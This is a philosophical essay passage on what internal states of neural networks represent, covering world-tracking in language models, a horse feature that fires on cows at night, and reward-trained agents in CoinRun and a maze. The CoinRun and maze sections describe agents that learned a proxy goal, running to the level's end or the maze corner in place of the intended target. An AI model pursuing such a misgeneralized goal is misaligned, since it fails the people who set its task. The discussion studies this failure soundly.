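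Even a model whose only task is prediction might use a state that is about capitals. To continue a story whose narrator is bad at geography, it might start from the right capital and then adjust the answer. Williams proposes a test in which researchers could change a model's activity to fit either the real capitals more closely or the cities people mention most often with each country. The two may differ, since people often mention Sydney with Australia and Lagos with Nigeria. If the first change improves the model's predictions more than the second, the model relies on its activity matching the real capitals.

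Chen and colleagues ran part of such an experiment in 2023. They pushed the activity that a city's name produced away from the value that matched the city's real location, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. But they scored whether the answers were true rather than probable, and they didn't make the comparison with patterns in text.

Experiments of this kind couldn't help with two situations that people would describe in the same words. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces the term "linguistically equivalent" for states of the world that can't be distinguished from text. A network doesn't need to distinguish such states to predict text, so H2O and XYZ in 1750 would count as one state.

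### The coin at the end of the level

Training by reward produced a lookalike in an experiment that Langosco and colleagues described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The layout changed from level to level, but during training the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the character still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

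The rewards had not distinguished between the two goals, as with the rat's light and tone. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

If content depends on what would have earned a reward, the network's goal was the coin, because reaching the end of the level without it would have earned nothing. That seems wrong for a network that runs past coins. On Dretske's theory, content depends instead on which internal state the training connected to the character's movements, and we have to look inside the network to find out.

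Running past the coin also doesn't show that the network misrepresented anything. It might have had an accurate coin detector with little influence on where the character went. Later work on a related network gives this possibility some support. Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse to cheese near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven groups of units that tracked the cheese and could partly redirect the mouse by changing those units' activity. So the network had information about the cheese even though it didn't always send the mouse there, and it may have been a mistake to ask whether its one real goal was the cheese or the corner.

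### A horse feature and a cow at night

Suppose a network that restores blurred pictures has a feature that responds to horses, and the feature also responds to a picture of a cow at night. The feature may represent horses and misrepresent the cow, or it may represent *horse or cow at night* and be correct. A researcher who labels features by what activates them will tend to choose the second description, and may conclude that the feature mixes two concepts when it represents one concept that the network sometimes misapplies.

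Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a similar example to criticise the idea that large networks are converging on the structure of reality. The evidence for this idea is that different networks increasingly treat the same inputs as similar. But two networks could agree because both confuse cows with horses in the dark. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study which found that larger networks provide more opportunities for accidental matches. When the researchers allowed for this, much of the apparent agreement disappeared.

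It would help to know what the feature leads to. If the network gives the dark shape a mane and a horse's head, it is using the feature as it does for real horses, and the restored picture will be wrong. If it produces something halfway between a horse and a cow, the disjunctive content fits better. This test doesn't rely only on an observer's opinion, because the mane would also be an error by the score used in training. Wu (2026) sets a stronger condition in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, that the failure be one within the system's own organisation. It is debatable whether a score chosen by the developers is enough to meet it.

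A defender of the disjunctive content could also say that the feature was right and the network went wrong afterwards, when it added the mane. To answer this, we need to know why training produced the feature. Unlike people who study frogs, researchers can investigate this by removing some of the pictures and training the network again. If the feature develops without pictures of cows at night but not without pictures of horses, horses probably explain why it is there. If responding to cows at night also improved the score, perhaps because both animals have four long legs, the feature may be about large four-legged animals, and neither response is a mistake.

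There may be no answer to what a single feature represents. Training scores the network's output, so a feature can respond to an odd assortment of things as long as that output is correct. One feature might respond to horses and to cows at night, and another to horses and sofas. Together they could pick out horses, and the concept would then belong to the combination. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that some of a network's contents don't correspond to any human concept, in which case both of our descriptions of the feature could be wrong.

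If no cow at night appeared in training, training never penalized the network for responding to one. Whether further training would remove the response depends on the task. Training the network to restore pictures of farms at night would probably weaken the response, while training it to warn drivers about large animals on the road would strengthen it. So if a response is a mistake when further training would remove it, whether the network is wrong about the cow now depends on a choice the developers haven't yet made, and it is hard to see why it should.
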